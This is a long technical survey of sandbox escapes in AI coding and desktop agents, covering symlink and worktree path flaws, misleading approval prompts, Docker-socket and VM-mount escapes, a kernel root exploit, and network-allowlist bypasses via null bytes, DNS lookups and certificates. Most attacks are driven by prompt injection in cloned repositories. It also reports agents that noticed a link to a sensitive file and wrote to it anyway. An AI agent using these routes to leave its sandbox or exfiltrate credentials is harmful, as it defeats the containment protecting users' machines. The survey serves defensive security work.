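Codex also applies the remedy to Git's folder. If there is a pointer file in place of that folder, Codex protects the folder it points to as well, according to OpenAI. When Bolin first added the protection on macOS, he noted in *core-agent-ide/AGENTS.md* that the pointer case was something to handle later. Protecting the folder is sounder than guarding a single file name, but the documented rule covers the repository at the top of the workspace. Cohen's attack on Cursor created a new repository in a subfolder, so a similar rule might not have stopped it.

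Read-only files also interfere with ordinary work. If Git's whole folder is locked, the agent has to ask before each commit or branch switch. Cursor protects only the configuration and hooks, which lets the agent commit. But this protection can still block routine jobs such as connecting the project to a new server, because Git stores the server's address in the same configuration file as fsmonitor.

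Python environments are even harder to protect, because installing a package changes the environment, and an agent that can't install packages often can't run the tests. Lisichkin suggests protecting only the interpreter and the files that mark a folder as an environment. The agent could then add packages to an existing environment but could not create a new one, which is often the first step in setting up a project. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-73217* suggests keeping environments outside the workspace, where the agent can't alter the interpreter. The agent can't install packages there either, so the developer has to install them or grant it access.

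A stricter version would allow writes only to a short list of approved paths. Lisichkin considers this better than a denylist but warns that it "breaks real work the first week". Agents create files that nobody planned for, and a list loose enough to permit them may also permit dangerous ones.

For these reasons Lisichkin prefers to change the programs that read the files, so that an editor never automatically runs configuration written by an agent. Cohen and colleagues likewise want helper programs to run under the agent's restrictions where possible, and want tools to record whether a file came from the user, the original project or the agent. An editor could then run the user's tasks as before and ask only about the agent's.

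This approach lets the agent edit the project freely and can also protect against hostile files that arrived with it, but the developer loses some automation. In VS Code's restricted mode, for example, debugging is unavailable and some of the services that check code as the developer types may not run. The protection also has to cover every program that reads the project, including extensions the developer installed that the vendor has never examined.

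## Claude Code and Cursor: symbolic links and Git worktrees

A rule against changing dangerous files works only if the coding tool can determine which file a write will reach. The operating system resolves a path again each time a program uses it. If part of the path is a symbolic link, anyone who can change the link can change which file the path leads to. A tool may therefore check a path that leads to a harmless file in the workspace, then write to a different file through the same path because the link changed in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

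### The same problem in a sandbox from 2003

Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, described how such flaws troubled Janus, a research sandbox he worked on. Janus filtered system calls. When a confined program asked to open a file, Janus paused it, compared the request with a policy, and either refused or let the kernel go ahead. Another process in the same sandbox could act between the check and the opening of the file:

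1. A program asks to open a path for writing. The path is a link to a file that the policy lets it change.
2. Janus follows the link, finds the permitted file and approves the request.
3. A second process replaces the link with one that leads to a read-only file.
4. The kernel follows the new link and opens the read-only file for writing.

Garfinkel considered several restrictions on symbolic links, and each left a gap. A ban on creating links to protected files did not cover links that already existed. If the sandbox also banned renaming links, a process could still rename a folder that contained one. Refusing to open links failed because the kernel's option for this checked only the last part of the path. Resolving the path first and opening the resolved version also failed, because a process could replace part of that path with a link before the kernel used it.

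Janus also had bugs unrelated to timing. At first it resolved paths with its own code, which missed some of the kernel's rules. For example, two processes can have different root folders, so the same path can lead them to different files. Garfinkel's team eventually had Janus call the kernel's code instead. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* later demonstrated timing attacks against three other tools that filtered system calls as well.

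Coding sandboxes mostly avoid this race for the commands they confine, because the kernel applies the limits when it opens a file. But a coding tool's file-editing functions often run outside the sandbox and rely on the tool's own code to check paths, as Janus did.

### Claude Code's file tool and a link from the sandbox

CVE-2026-39861 arose from the interaction between Claude Code's sandboxed shell commands and its built-in file tools, which run outside the sandbox. OSV's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it. Creating the link changed only the workspace, so the write rules allowed it. When Claude Code later wrote to a path through the link, its unsandboxed process followed the link and changed a file outside the workspace without asking the user.

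The escape required both the sandboxed command and Claude Code. The kernel would have blocked the command from writing outside the sandbox, and Claude Code would not have written to the outside path on its own. Claude Code was a confused deputy that used the developer's authority on a path the attacker had prepared. Together, the two programs could write to arbitrary locations, which could lead to running code outside the sandbox. Testing either program alone could easily have missed the problem.

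The attacker needed a prompt injection to get the command run, but did not need the careful timing of Garfinkel's example, because the link could stay in place until Claude Code used it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64.

Forbidding links that point outside the workspace would be a poor general fix. As with Janus, it would miss links that already existed. It would also disrupt ordinary work, because Python virtual environments often link to an interpreter installed elsewhere on the machine.

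Claude Code had an earlier flaw involving symbolic links. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) describes how a link to a forbidden file could get around the rule denying access to it, because the check did not account for links. OSV rates that flaw only 2.3.

### Cursor's fallback to the unchecked path

Cursor did resolve links before its agent wrote a file, and checked that the path's real location was inside the workspace. CVE-2026-50549 arose when Cursor could not work out that location. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), it then fell back to the original path and wrote without approval. The original path looked safe because the link itself was inside the workspace.

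A hijacked agent could make the check fail by pointing the link at a file that did not exist yet or by removing read permission from part of the path. Without that permission, Cursor could not find out where the path led, but it could still write through it.

The fallback may have been there because agents often create new files, and a simple attempt to resolve the path of a file that doesn't exist yet will fail. A safer check would resolve the folder that will contain the new file, make sure that no link already has the new file's name, and refuse the write if either step fails.

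Ravia used the flaw to overwrite the same helper program as in the working-directory attack, so later commands ran without a sandbox. An outside attacker usually can't create symbolic links on someone else's machine. With coding tools this was easy even without prompt injection, because Git can store links in a repository and recreate them when a developer clones it.

Version 3.0 fixed this flaw too, but Cursor did not confirm that to Ravia's team until 1 June, two months after the release.

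### Claude Code's worktrees

A Git worktree is an extra working copy of a repository in its own folder. It lets a developer have two branches open at once, or several agents work on one project without overwriting each other's files.

CVE-2026-55607 began with Claude Code allowing a worktree to be named ".git", the name Git looks for to find a repository's data. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55607* explains that this could make Git treat the project's top folder as its data folder. Files the attacker had put in the project then became Git's configuration, including fsmonitor, the setting that names a program for Git to start. The attacker also replaced the folder where Claude Code keeps its worktrees with a link to the developer's home folder.

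According to OSV's *Claude Code* (2026), an attacker could overwrite a shell startup file to run code outside Seatbelt's limits. The attack required the developer to clone a malicious repository that contained a prompt injection and run Claude Code on it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) credits the report to a researcher called metnew.

Claude Code wrongly treated a worktree's name as only a label and its own worktree folder as actually inside the project. A complete fix has to correct both errors. The flaw affected versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162, and nearly a hundred of those version numbers had the earlier fix for file writes but still mishandled links in worktrees. This is the usual problem with checking paths in a program's own code, because every feature that accepts a path needs the check.

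Worktrees also gave malicious repositories a way around Claude Code's trust dialog. Git uses a file called "commondir" to record where a worktree's shared data is. OSV's *Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir trust dialog bypass* (2026) explains that versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used this file to decide whether the user trusted a folder, without checking the file's contents. A malicious repository could therefore list a folder the user had already trusted, and Claude Code would skip the dialog.

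### Six assistants and a misleading approval

Asking the user to approve each edit does not help if the prompt shows the wrong file. On 8 July 2026, the security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that six coding assistants followed symbolic links out of the workspace. Wiz built a repository in which an apparent project settings file was a symbolic link to the list of SSH keys that may log in to the developer's account. The README's instructions were to add a line containing the attacker's key to this file. The user only had to ask the assistant to set up the project.

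Reports of the finding correctly described three of the six tools, which showed the user an approval that did not match the file that changed. The other three wrote to the file before asking or did not ask at all.

| Tool | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name, before the write | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | A view of the change with the link's name, before the write | Fixed |
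| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name, before the write | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the write | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report |

In Claude Code, Amazon Q and Augment, the model detected the link or the real file behind it, but none of the three stopped. Claude Code's prompt omitted this information. Augment's chat mentioned that the settings file was really a shell configuration file, but Augment changed it without requesting approval. Augment also followed links when reading files. When asked about Amazon cloud keys in the project, it opened a test file of fake credentials outside the workspace and displayed the contents in the chat.

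Wiz lists the versions it tested for most of the tools but doesn't report success rates. It also sells a product that detects this attack. Adding an SSH key lets an attacker in only if the machine accepts SSH connections, and many laptops don't. Changing a shell startup file, Wiz's other target, works without SSH connections because the attacker's code runs when the developer next opens a terminal.

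Cursor's fix has the same CVE number as the flaw Ravia reported, but Ravia's and Wiz's demonstrations differed. Cursor wrote without approval in Ravia's attack, while in Wiz's the user clicked Accept on a change to what looked like a project file.

Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the prompt hides what the user is agreeing to, and noted that newer versions of Claude Code resolve links and show a warning. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that version 2.1.32 had introduced the warning nine days before the report. But Wiz lists the version it tested as 2.1.42, which should have had the warning. Perhaps the warning did not cover Wiz's case, but the published exchange doesn't confirm this.

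Adversa AI found a similar mismatch in an attack it calls SymJack. The developer approves what looks like copying a video file, but a symbolic link sends the copy elsewhere. Adversa says the attack worked on six companies' products, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and xAI's Grok Build. According to SecurityWeek, Google rejected Adversa's report because the user had explicitly approved the action, although Google fixed the Antigravity flaw that Wiz found.

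### Measuring the gap between tool calls

An agent can also check something in one tool call and act on it in the next. Rashidi found only two papers on check-then-use flaws among 39 on the security of agents' actions. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports one of the few measurements of these flaws, using office-style tasks involving banking, Slack messages, travel and documents.

They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite for agents, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and weren't prompt-injection tests. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it had not changed. By this test, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. This measures how often the tasks create an opportunity for attack, not how often attacks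 succeed, because nobody attacked the agent.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage a separate check and action reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls** for risky pairs caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the correct sequences, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. GPT-4o had chosen the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, without seeing the task.
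- **Combining two calls into one tool** cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks, because the model no longer had to process the first result before making the second call.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. This result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain why so few runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. The gap shrank by 95%, but a shorter gap is still less safe than a single operation. A hostile program on the same machine can act within a few hundredths of a second, and a link that is already in place works without a gap.

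### Opening the file once

A tool can close the gap by having the kernel resolve and open the path in one step, and only if every part of the path stays inside the workspace. The tool then writes to the open file without looking up the path again, so changing the link afterwards has no effect. Linux's openat2 system call does this, and the 2026 patch to runc likewise keeps using a file it has already opened. If the kernel rejects the path, the tool has to stop or ask the user, since trying again with the unchecked path would repeat Cursor's mistake.

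Wiz recommends resolving symbolic links before showing the approval prompt, warning about targets outside the workspace, and never writing before the user agrees. This would correct the misleading prompts, but a process still running in the sandbox could change a link while the user reads. To prevent this, the tool should open the file before it asks and write to that same open file after approval. For a new file, it can hold the containing folder open instead.

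Vendors can also put the file tools and Git under the same limits as the agent's commands. The kernel would then refuse a write outside the workspace even if the tool had mishandled the path, which would have blocked the outside writes in all three CVEs described here. Garfinkel instead suggested having a trusted program outside the sandbox open files for the confined program. Claude Code's file tool had much the same role, and CVE-2026-39861 shows how much that design depends on the trusted program handling every path correctly.

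Shared limits make some legitimate edits harder. If a developer wanted the agent to change a shell startup file, for example, the tool would need a separate way to make approved changes outside the workspace, and it would need to handle links just as carefully there. Shared limits also do little to prevent reading through a link, as Augment did, if the sandbox already lets commands read most of the machine.

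## Docker Desktop and Claude Cowork: host services and shared folders

Even if a coding tool resolves every path correctly, its sandbox can fail because the policy permits too much or because the agent can reach a host service with wider access than its own. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile begins with a default for every operation its other rules don't mention, which makes the profile either a denylist or an allowlist.

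### Antigravity's denylist

Google's Antigravity editor used a profile that allowed everything by default, so its developers had to identify and forbid every dangerous macOS feature. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes what they missed in build 1.15.8.

The profile let the agent contact Launch Services, the part of macOS that opens applications and documents. A program started this way is a child of Launch Services, not of the agent, so it does not inherit the agent's sandbox. To defend against this, macOS puts a provenance tag on files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services will not run a program that has the tag.

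But some file systems cannot store such tags. The researcher Gergely Kalman used one of them to get around the check, and in July 2023 Apple restricted what sandboxed processes could do there (CVE-2023-32364). Lisichkin found that these restrictions did not protect Antigravity's users, because the profile let the agent attach a file system of this type and build an application on it. Launch Services found no tag and started the application outside the sandbox. In the demonstration, the application changed a shell startup file and contacted an outside server.

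The attack worked only with Secure Mode off, the separate terminal sandbox on, and Antigravity set to run commands without asking. Secure Mode is on by default, so users who kept the default settings were safe from it. Lisichkin argues that people choose automatic execution once they tire of approving commands, and that those who also turn on the sandbox do so to stop worrying. That is plausible, but the post gives no figures for how many people used these settings together.

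A new rule against attaching file systems would have stopped only this attack. Lisichkin therefore recommends forbidding everything by default and permitting only what the agent needs. This takes more work, because ordinary programs depend on many small system services and can hang without explanation if the profile leaves one out. A developer might spend a week finding the missing services.

### A request to Docker

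Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI used profiles that denied everything by default, which blocked the route through Launch Services. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, still escaped all three with nearly the same attack, using Docker Desktop, a program many developers use to run containers on a Mac.

Containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop runs them in a Linux virtual machine. Other programs on the Mac send Docker requests through its control socket. Docker has much wider access than the agent, and it carries out requests without checking whether the sender is in a sandbox. It also shares the user's home folder with the virtual machine so that developers can work on their projects inside containers. It does this through VirtioFS, which gives virtual machines access to folders on their host.

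The sandboxes stopped the agent from writing outside the workspace but let it run Docker's command-line program and connect to the socket. The agent asked Docker to start a privileged container and share only a workspace folder with it, so the request named no forbidden location. Privileged mode gave the container access to the devices of Docker's virtual machine. The container could then use the VirtioFS connection to read and change the user's whole home folder, including SSH keys and browser data. In the demonstration, the agent altered a shell startup file so that the Calculator app opened with every new terminal.

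Seatbelt worked correctly throughout, because the agent's own process never wrote anywhere it shouldn't. Docker was a confused deputy that made the forbidden writes on the agent's behalf. A virtual machine would normally confine a privileged container, but this virtual machine had a writable connection to the user's files.

The attack worked only if Docker Desktop was running, the model followed the injected instructions, and the sandbox allowed network access. The agent needed the network to download the files for its container. It also needed network permission to contact Docker, because macOS treats a connection to a Unix socket as a network operation, even though no data leaves the machine.

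Codex blocks the network by default, and Cursor's users had to turn on network access for commands that run automatically. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile leaves the network open, so its users may have needed only to turn on the sandbox and have Docker running. This seems to conflict with Lisichkin's description of Gemini CLI as closed by default, and Lisichkin doesn't say which profile the test used.

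Cursor accepted the report as a high-severity flaw and fixed it. The summary table by Cohen and colleagues lists the Docker issue as fixed without separating the products, but Lisichkin's post describes a fix only from Cursor. OpenAI told Lisichkin that in Codex's current permission system, a proxy controls access to Unix sockets and refuses each one unless the user's settings allow it. A user can therefore let the agent download a package without also letting it send commands to Docker, two permissions that macOS treats as one. The Gemini CLI team considered the risk already documented.

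Blocking only Docker's socket would be another denylist. Cohen and colleagues mention build services, emulators and local databases among the other programs on a developer's machine that might act for an agent. They advise restricting access to privileged services unless the agent needs them. Lisichkin's longer-term suggestions include gVisor and stronger containers. These would make the host's kernel harder to attack, but would not have stopped this attack if the agent could still contact Docker.

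### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, began with a stronger barrier than Seatbelt. Most of its users are not programmers, so Anthropic did not expect them to judge whether a shell command was safe. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) explains that the company instead put the agent in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The user chose a folder to share. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine had access to that folder and the one holding Claude's settings, and "nothing else on the host is visible".

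In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it could run the agent's commands without the sandbox, as Claude Code can. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond at all. Anthropic then moved the agent loop, which communicates with the model and carries out its tool calls, onto the host. Only shell commands and code that Claude wrote still ran in the virtual machine.

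Anthropic also moved local Model Context Protocol servers onto the host, partly because some need to work with other programs there, such as databases. It says that moving the agent loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confined the code the agent ran. However, the agent's file tools now worked directly on the host, without the virtual machine's protection. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes an "application-layer permission system" that keeps these tools inside the connected folders. Confining them therefore depends on the application's own checks, including correct handling of symbolic links.

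Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine. Two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they should still work if the agent becomes root inside it. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic kept them simple because it expected the outer two to provide most of the isolation.

### SharedRoot on macOS

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that an agent with root access in the virtual machine could reach far more than the shared folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes the attack, which the researchers named SharedRoot. The researchers connected a single folder to Cowork on a Mac. Techzine reports that after one command from them, the agent read and changed files outside that folder.

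The agent's code ran in the virtual machine as an ordinary user, behind a filter on its system calls. A program running as root gave it access to the folder the user had connected. But Cowork had also mounted the Mac's entire file system in the virtual machine, with write access, and relied on the virtual machine's kernel to hide it from everyone except root.

To become root, the agent exploited a bug in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331:

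1. The agent created a user namespace, which Linux lets ordinary users do by default. Inside it, the agent had some of root's capabilities, including the right to configure the namespace's network.
2. It set up a traffic rule that needed a kernel module for editing network packets. The kernel loaded the module automatically.
3. The module had a mistake in how it protected shared memory. Before changing a packet, it made a private copy of the part it expected to change, but it worked out the size of that part too early. The change could therefore land outside the copy.
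4. The agent used this to become root in the virtual machine, where it could open the hidden mount.

User namespaces protect the host against several attacks on containers, but in SharedRoot a user namespace helped the attacker by giving an unprivileged process access to kernel code it could not otherwise have used.

The agent was root in the virtual machine but not on the Mac. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) explains that the attack exposed the files the logged-in user could access. Those still include SSH keys and cloud credentials. Cowork keeps its own credentials in the Mac's keychain, outside the virtual machine, but many other programs store theirs as ordinary files in the home folder.

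This was a sandbox escape even though the hypervisor, the software that separates a virtual machine from its host, worked correctly. Anthropic had said that nothing else on the host was visible, but the attack showed that this was true only if the agent never became root. The limit on which files the agent could reach should have been among those enforced from outside the virtual machine, but in the version the researchers attacked, the virtual machine's own kernel enforced it.

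Techzine reports that a patch for the kernel bug had been out since mid-June, although TechRadar called the bug a zero-day, meaning a flaw with no patch available. Updating macOS does not replace the Linux kernel inside Cowork. A virtual machine with its own kernel needs its own updates, much as an app with a built-in browser does.

Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million people had used Cowork locally on macOS and were potentially vulnerable. According to SOCRadar, nobody has confirmed an attack on a real user. The researchers demonstrated SharedRoot on their own Mac.

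Anthropic responded by making Cowork run in the cloud by default. The Next Web reports no direct fix for local sessions, and their users remained exposed unless they tightened their own settings. Anthropic has since restricted local use further. According to its *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the only tasks that still run locally on Pro and Max plans are those that users started on their own device before 6 October 2026. Existing desktop installations at organisations can also continue to run locally.

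Updating the kernel or preventing ordinary users in the virtual machine from creating user namespaces would stop this version of SharedRoot, but neither would protect against another bug that gives an agent root. The lasting fix is for the host to share only the folder that the user chose, so that an agent with root in the virtual machine finds no other host files there.

### Armadin's chain on Windows

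The security company Armadin published a different attack on Cowork on 1 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), the attack let Armadin run any command as root inside Cowork's sandbox, and a second flaw removed the sandbox's network restrictions. Armadin confirmed that the attack worked on version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop for Windows. Anthropic declined the report in March because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

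SharedRoot began inside the virtual machine and reached the host, while Armadin's attacker began on the host and got into the virtual machine. Removing the virtual machine's network limits is an escape, because it can then contact addresses that its policy forbids. Running commands as root inside the virtual machine is not an escape in itself, since it has no effect outside.

The attacker gains less than in SharedRoot, though, because someone who can run code on the host can usually already read the user's files and use the internet. The virtual machine might still be a useful place to hide. Anthropic says that companies' security software cannot inspect what happens inside it, so malware could be harder to detect there than if it ran directly on Windows.

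A flaw in the macOS version had a similar starting point. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) reports that Cowork started its virtual machine without checking whether the contents of its disk image had been altered. Malicious code running under the user's account could change the image, and the changes would take effect each time the virtual machine started. This would give an attacker lasting control of the virtual machine and access to its shared folders. Rapid7 advises upgrading Claude Desktop to a version later than 1.2278.0.

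Both attacks show that Cowork's virtual machine is secure only if the host is trustworthy. They matter less for prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions reach the agent first and the virtual machine is meant to protect the host.

### Folder limits in other virtual machines

Cowork was not the only product whose virtual machine allowed more access to shared folders than its users intended.

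BoxLite, a service that runs untrusted code in small virtual machines, let users share a folder as read-only. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46695* (2026) explains that the library BoxLite used to run the machines could not share folders as read-only, so code inside could write to them until BoxLite fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0. A developer might have shared reference files assuming that even malicious code could not change them.

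Kata Containers, whose separate kernels stop Copy Fail from reaching the host, had a flaw in the program that shares folders with the virtual machine. By default, people who created workloads could add their own startup options to that program. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-43453* (2026) describes how an attacker could use these options to share the host's whole file system. A second default setting let the attacker open a debugging console in the virtual machine and mount the files. The attacker could then read or change any file on the host, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026).

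| Product | Intended access | Possible access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents with Docker Desktop | Writing in the workspace | Reading and writing in the home folder | Cursor fixed it; Codex refuses access to sockets unless the user allows it |
| Claude Cowork on macOS | One connected folder and Claude's settings | All files open to the logged-in user | Cloud sessions by default |
| BoxLite | Reading a shared folder | Writing to it as well | Fixed in version 0.9.0 |
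| Kata Containers | Folders that the operator shares | The host's whole file system | Fixed in version 3.31.0 |

None of these attacks broke through a hypervisor. Anthropic reports that, in its own products, the standard isolation software has held up, while the parts its engineers built around it have failed. Attackers and researchers have tested hypervisors for many years, but each product often arranges its shared folders in a new way. A virtual machine protects the files its host doesn't share with it, but the security of shared files depends on who sets the limits and whether the host enforces them.

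### What users lose by sharing less

Blocking Docker's socket is simple, but many projects need Docker for their tests, for example to start a temporary database. An agent without access to Docker cannot run those tests. The developer has to start the database by hand or approve the agent's requests to use Docker, and approving them all in advance would restore the original risk. A vendor could instead give the agent a separate copy of Docker in a virtual machine that shares only the workspace with the host. The tests would still work, but this setup would need extra memory and a second set of downloaded images.

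Cowork's users have a similar choice about which folders to share. Someone who wants help with an expense report may have receipts in one folder and the spreadsheet in another. Sharing the whole home folder is the quickest way to cover both, but it gives the agent nearly everything the SharedRoot attack obtained. Anthropic lets administrators restrict which folders employees can attach, which prevents the worst choices, but an employee who needs a file from somewhere else has to copy it into an allowed folder or ask for a change.

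Cowork can also limit what the agent does inside a shared folder. The agent can't damage files in a read-only folder, but it has to save its results elsewhere. Another mode lets the agent change files but not delete them, which rules out jobs such as clearing duplicates. This mode protects files only partially, because the agent can still destroy a document's contents by overwriting them.

Running Cowork in the cloud removes the virtual machine from the user's computer, along with the mount that SharedRoot used. Each session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and by default the sandbox cannot reach the user's private network. But any local file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. That may be unacceptable for a firm whose contracts require it to keep client files on its own machines. Cloud sessions also cannot run local Model Context Protocol servers.

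Cloud sessions can still reach the user's files through the Claude Desktop app while the app is online. According to Anthropic, the app opens only folders the user has connected and checks each request against the user's permissions. It runs on the host with the user's authority, so a mistake in those checks could expose other files, as happened with Claude Code's file tools. A user can avoid this risk by connecting no folders and uploading each file by hand, but then has to download the results and put them back.

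## Claude Code, Docker and Vercel: network allowlists and credentials

Even if a developer shares few folders with a coding agent, the agent has to read the project's source code, and it often needs a key to fetch private packages or call an online service. An attacker who can send the code or the key out over the network doesn't need to change a file or start a program on the host.

Such a leak is a sandbox escape if the sandbox's stated limits should have prevented it. A network policy lists the destinations the confined code may contact, so data that arrives anywhere else has crossed those limits. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, makes the same argument for Vercel, a hosting company that runs untrusted code in microVMs. The virtual machine can work as designed while the code inside it uploads private files. Vercel has a reason to stress this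 because it sells a network filter with its sandboxes, but the argument holds for any product.

If the policy leaves the network open, the same leak is not an escape. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile leaves it open, and so do Vercel's sandboxes until the customer sets a stricter policy.

### How a filter checks a destination

Computers on the internet connect to numeric addresses, but people usually write allowlists with host names. A large service may have many addresses that change often, and one address may serve many unrelated websites. Before a program connects, it normally looks up the host name's address in the domain name system (DNS).

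Claude Code's proxy depends on the sandboxed program to send it the host name. Vercel's firewall does not need the program to cooperate, because Linux redirects all outgoing TCP connections and name lookups through it. For an encrypted connection to a website, it works like this:

1. The program begins the connection by sending the host name it wants, before encryption starts.
2. The firewall reads that name and compares it with the allowed domains. It also checks the numeric address against the customer's rules for address ranges.
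3. If the connection is allowed, the firewall passes the encrypted traffic along without decrypting it.

Both filters get the name from the code they are supposed to restrict, so they protect the user only if the approved name matches the data's destination.

### Claude Code's empty list and wildcard list

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported two ways past Claude Code's network filter. The earlier flaw, CVE-2025-66479, affected users who wanted to block all network access. According to Anthropic's documentation, an empty list of allowed domains would do this, but it allowed all access instead.

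The code checked whether the allowlist had any entries to decide both whether it needed a proxy and whether to restrict the network. With an empty list, the proxy had nothing to do, so the code left out both the proxy and the restrictions. Anthropic's fix separated the two decisions.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits a GitHub user called bendrucker with discovering the flaw, which Guan found independently a few days later. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code on 26 November 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives it a severity score of only 1.8, which is hard to reconcile with users getting no network protection when they chose the strictest setting.

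The later flaw affected users whose allowlist contained a wildcard entry, such as one that permits every host name ending in "google.com". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, an attacker's code could request a host name made up of the attacker's own domain, then a null byte, then the permitted domain. Many operating system functions treat a null byte, a character with the value zero, as the end of a piece of text.

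Claude Code's filter checked the ending of the host name and approved the request, but the operating system stopped reading at the null byte and connected to the attacker's domain. An allowlist entry for one exact host name would probably not have matched the longer text, and Guan's warning was about wildcard lists.

Google's fix to Gemini CLI's command check was faulty for a similar reason. The check and the program that ran the command interpreted the same text differently. Here, the proxy could have rejected any host name containing an invalid character.

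An attacker would normally have needed prompt injection to get the code running. The code could then have sent out anything the sandbox could read or reach. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) lists cloud and GitHub credentials, source code and internal services among the possible losses. Claude Code's default policy lets commands read nearly the whole machine, so the network filter was often the main protection for a developer's keys.

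The wildcard flaw dates from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. Anthropic says it fixed the flaw in version 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026, and that Guan's report arrived on 3 April. Guan names version 2.1.90 as the first safe one, but told Lyons that he does not dispute Anthropic's timeline. He objects that Anthropic fixed both flaws without an advisory for Claude Code itself.

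Guan advises anyone who used a wildcard allowlist on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period as a possible leak. OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026) notes no confirmed exploitation, but this is only weak reassurance because the filter would have handled a successful attack as an approved connection.

Guan also argues that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because it gives users false confidence. The argument fits the empty-list flaw, which removed the network limit for everyone who used that setting. It fits the wildcard flaw less well, because that filter still blocked ordinary requests to forbidden hosts and would have stopped a careless agent or an attacker who did not know the trick. In both cases, the limits on writing files still applied. But users who approve commands automatically because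 they trust the sandbox may well be worse off than users who read each prompt.

### Name lookups in Docker Sandboxes

A program can send data out before it connects to anything, because a DNS lookup is itself a message to the outside. Anyone who owns a domain can run the server that answers DNS queries for names within it. If sandboxed code looks up a name that begins with an encoded piece of a secret and ends with the attacker's domain, ordinary name servers pass the query to the attacker's server. The attacker can read that piece of the secret from the query, whatever the reply. Each name holds little text, so a large project would take many lookups, but an access key might need only one or two.

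Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product, checked web requests against an allowlist but did not apply the list to DNS lookups. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that the sandbox's DNS server forwarded every query to the host whenever the sandbox had an internet connection. Docker's threat model treats code in the sandbox as untrusted, so this forwarding broke the sandbox's stated limits. Docker disclosed the flaw in June 2026 and fixed it in version 0.33.0. OSV rates its severity at 5.7.

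This is close to the covert channels that Lampson described in 1973, because the lookup system is meant to find addresses, not to carry a customer's files. It is easier to close than a signal hidden in the machine's workload, since the filter can apply the same list to lookups. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a firewall that filters lookups this way when the customer allows particular domains.

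Vercel's protection depends on how the customer writes the policy. If the policy allows only IP address ranges, code can still look up any domain name and leak data through the lookups, even if the ranges cover only a private network. Vercel documents this limitation and tells customers to use domain rules or block lookups entirely, whereas the same leak in Docker's product counts as a vulnerability.

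### A certificate check in Vercel Sandbox

In October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed a data leak in Vercel Sandbox in which the confined code contacted only an approved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how the code sent that server a specially made digital certificate, a file that normally proves the identity of a website or program. When the server processed the certificate, it sent a request containing the data to the attacker's server.

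A certificate can have a field containing web addresses where the recipient can find information needed to check it. AIR probably used such a field, which would let the certificate's author choose both the destination and the text of the address. The approved server was then a confused deputy, because it used its own internet access to deliver the attacker's message.

Vercel's firewall could not detect this from the destination because the forbidden connection began on a machine it does not control. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said the leak was very hard to patch and that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how. AIR had found no evidence of attacks but could not rule them out because the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

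The practical risk depends on how many servers on a typical allowlist respond to certificates in this way. A customer can reduce it by allowing fewer servers, or by cutting off the network once the agent has what it needs.

### Sending data to permitted sites

An attacker may be able to steal files without exploiting a flaw in the filter. GitHub and the large storage services let anyone open an account and upload files. If a sandbox's allowlist includes one of their host names, hostile code can use the attacker's password or key to upload the developer's files to the attacker's account, and the filter will allow the connection. Cursor's default allowlist includes GitHub.

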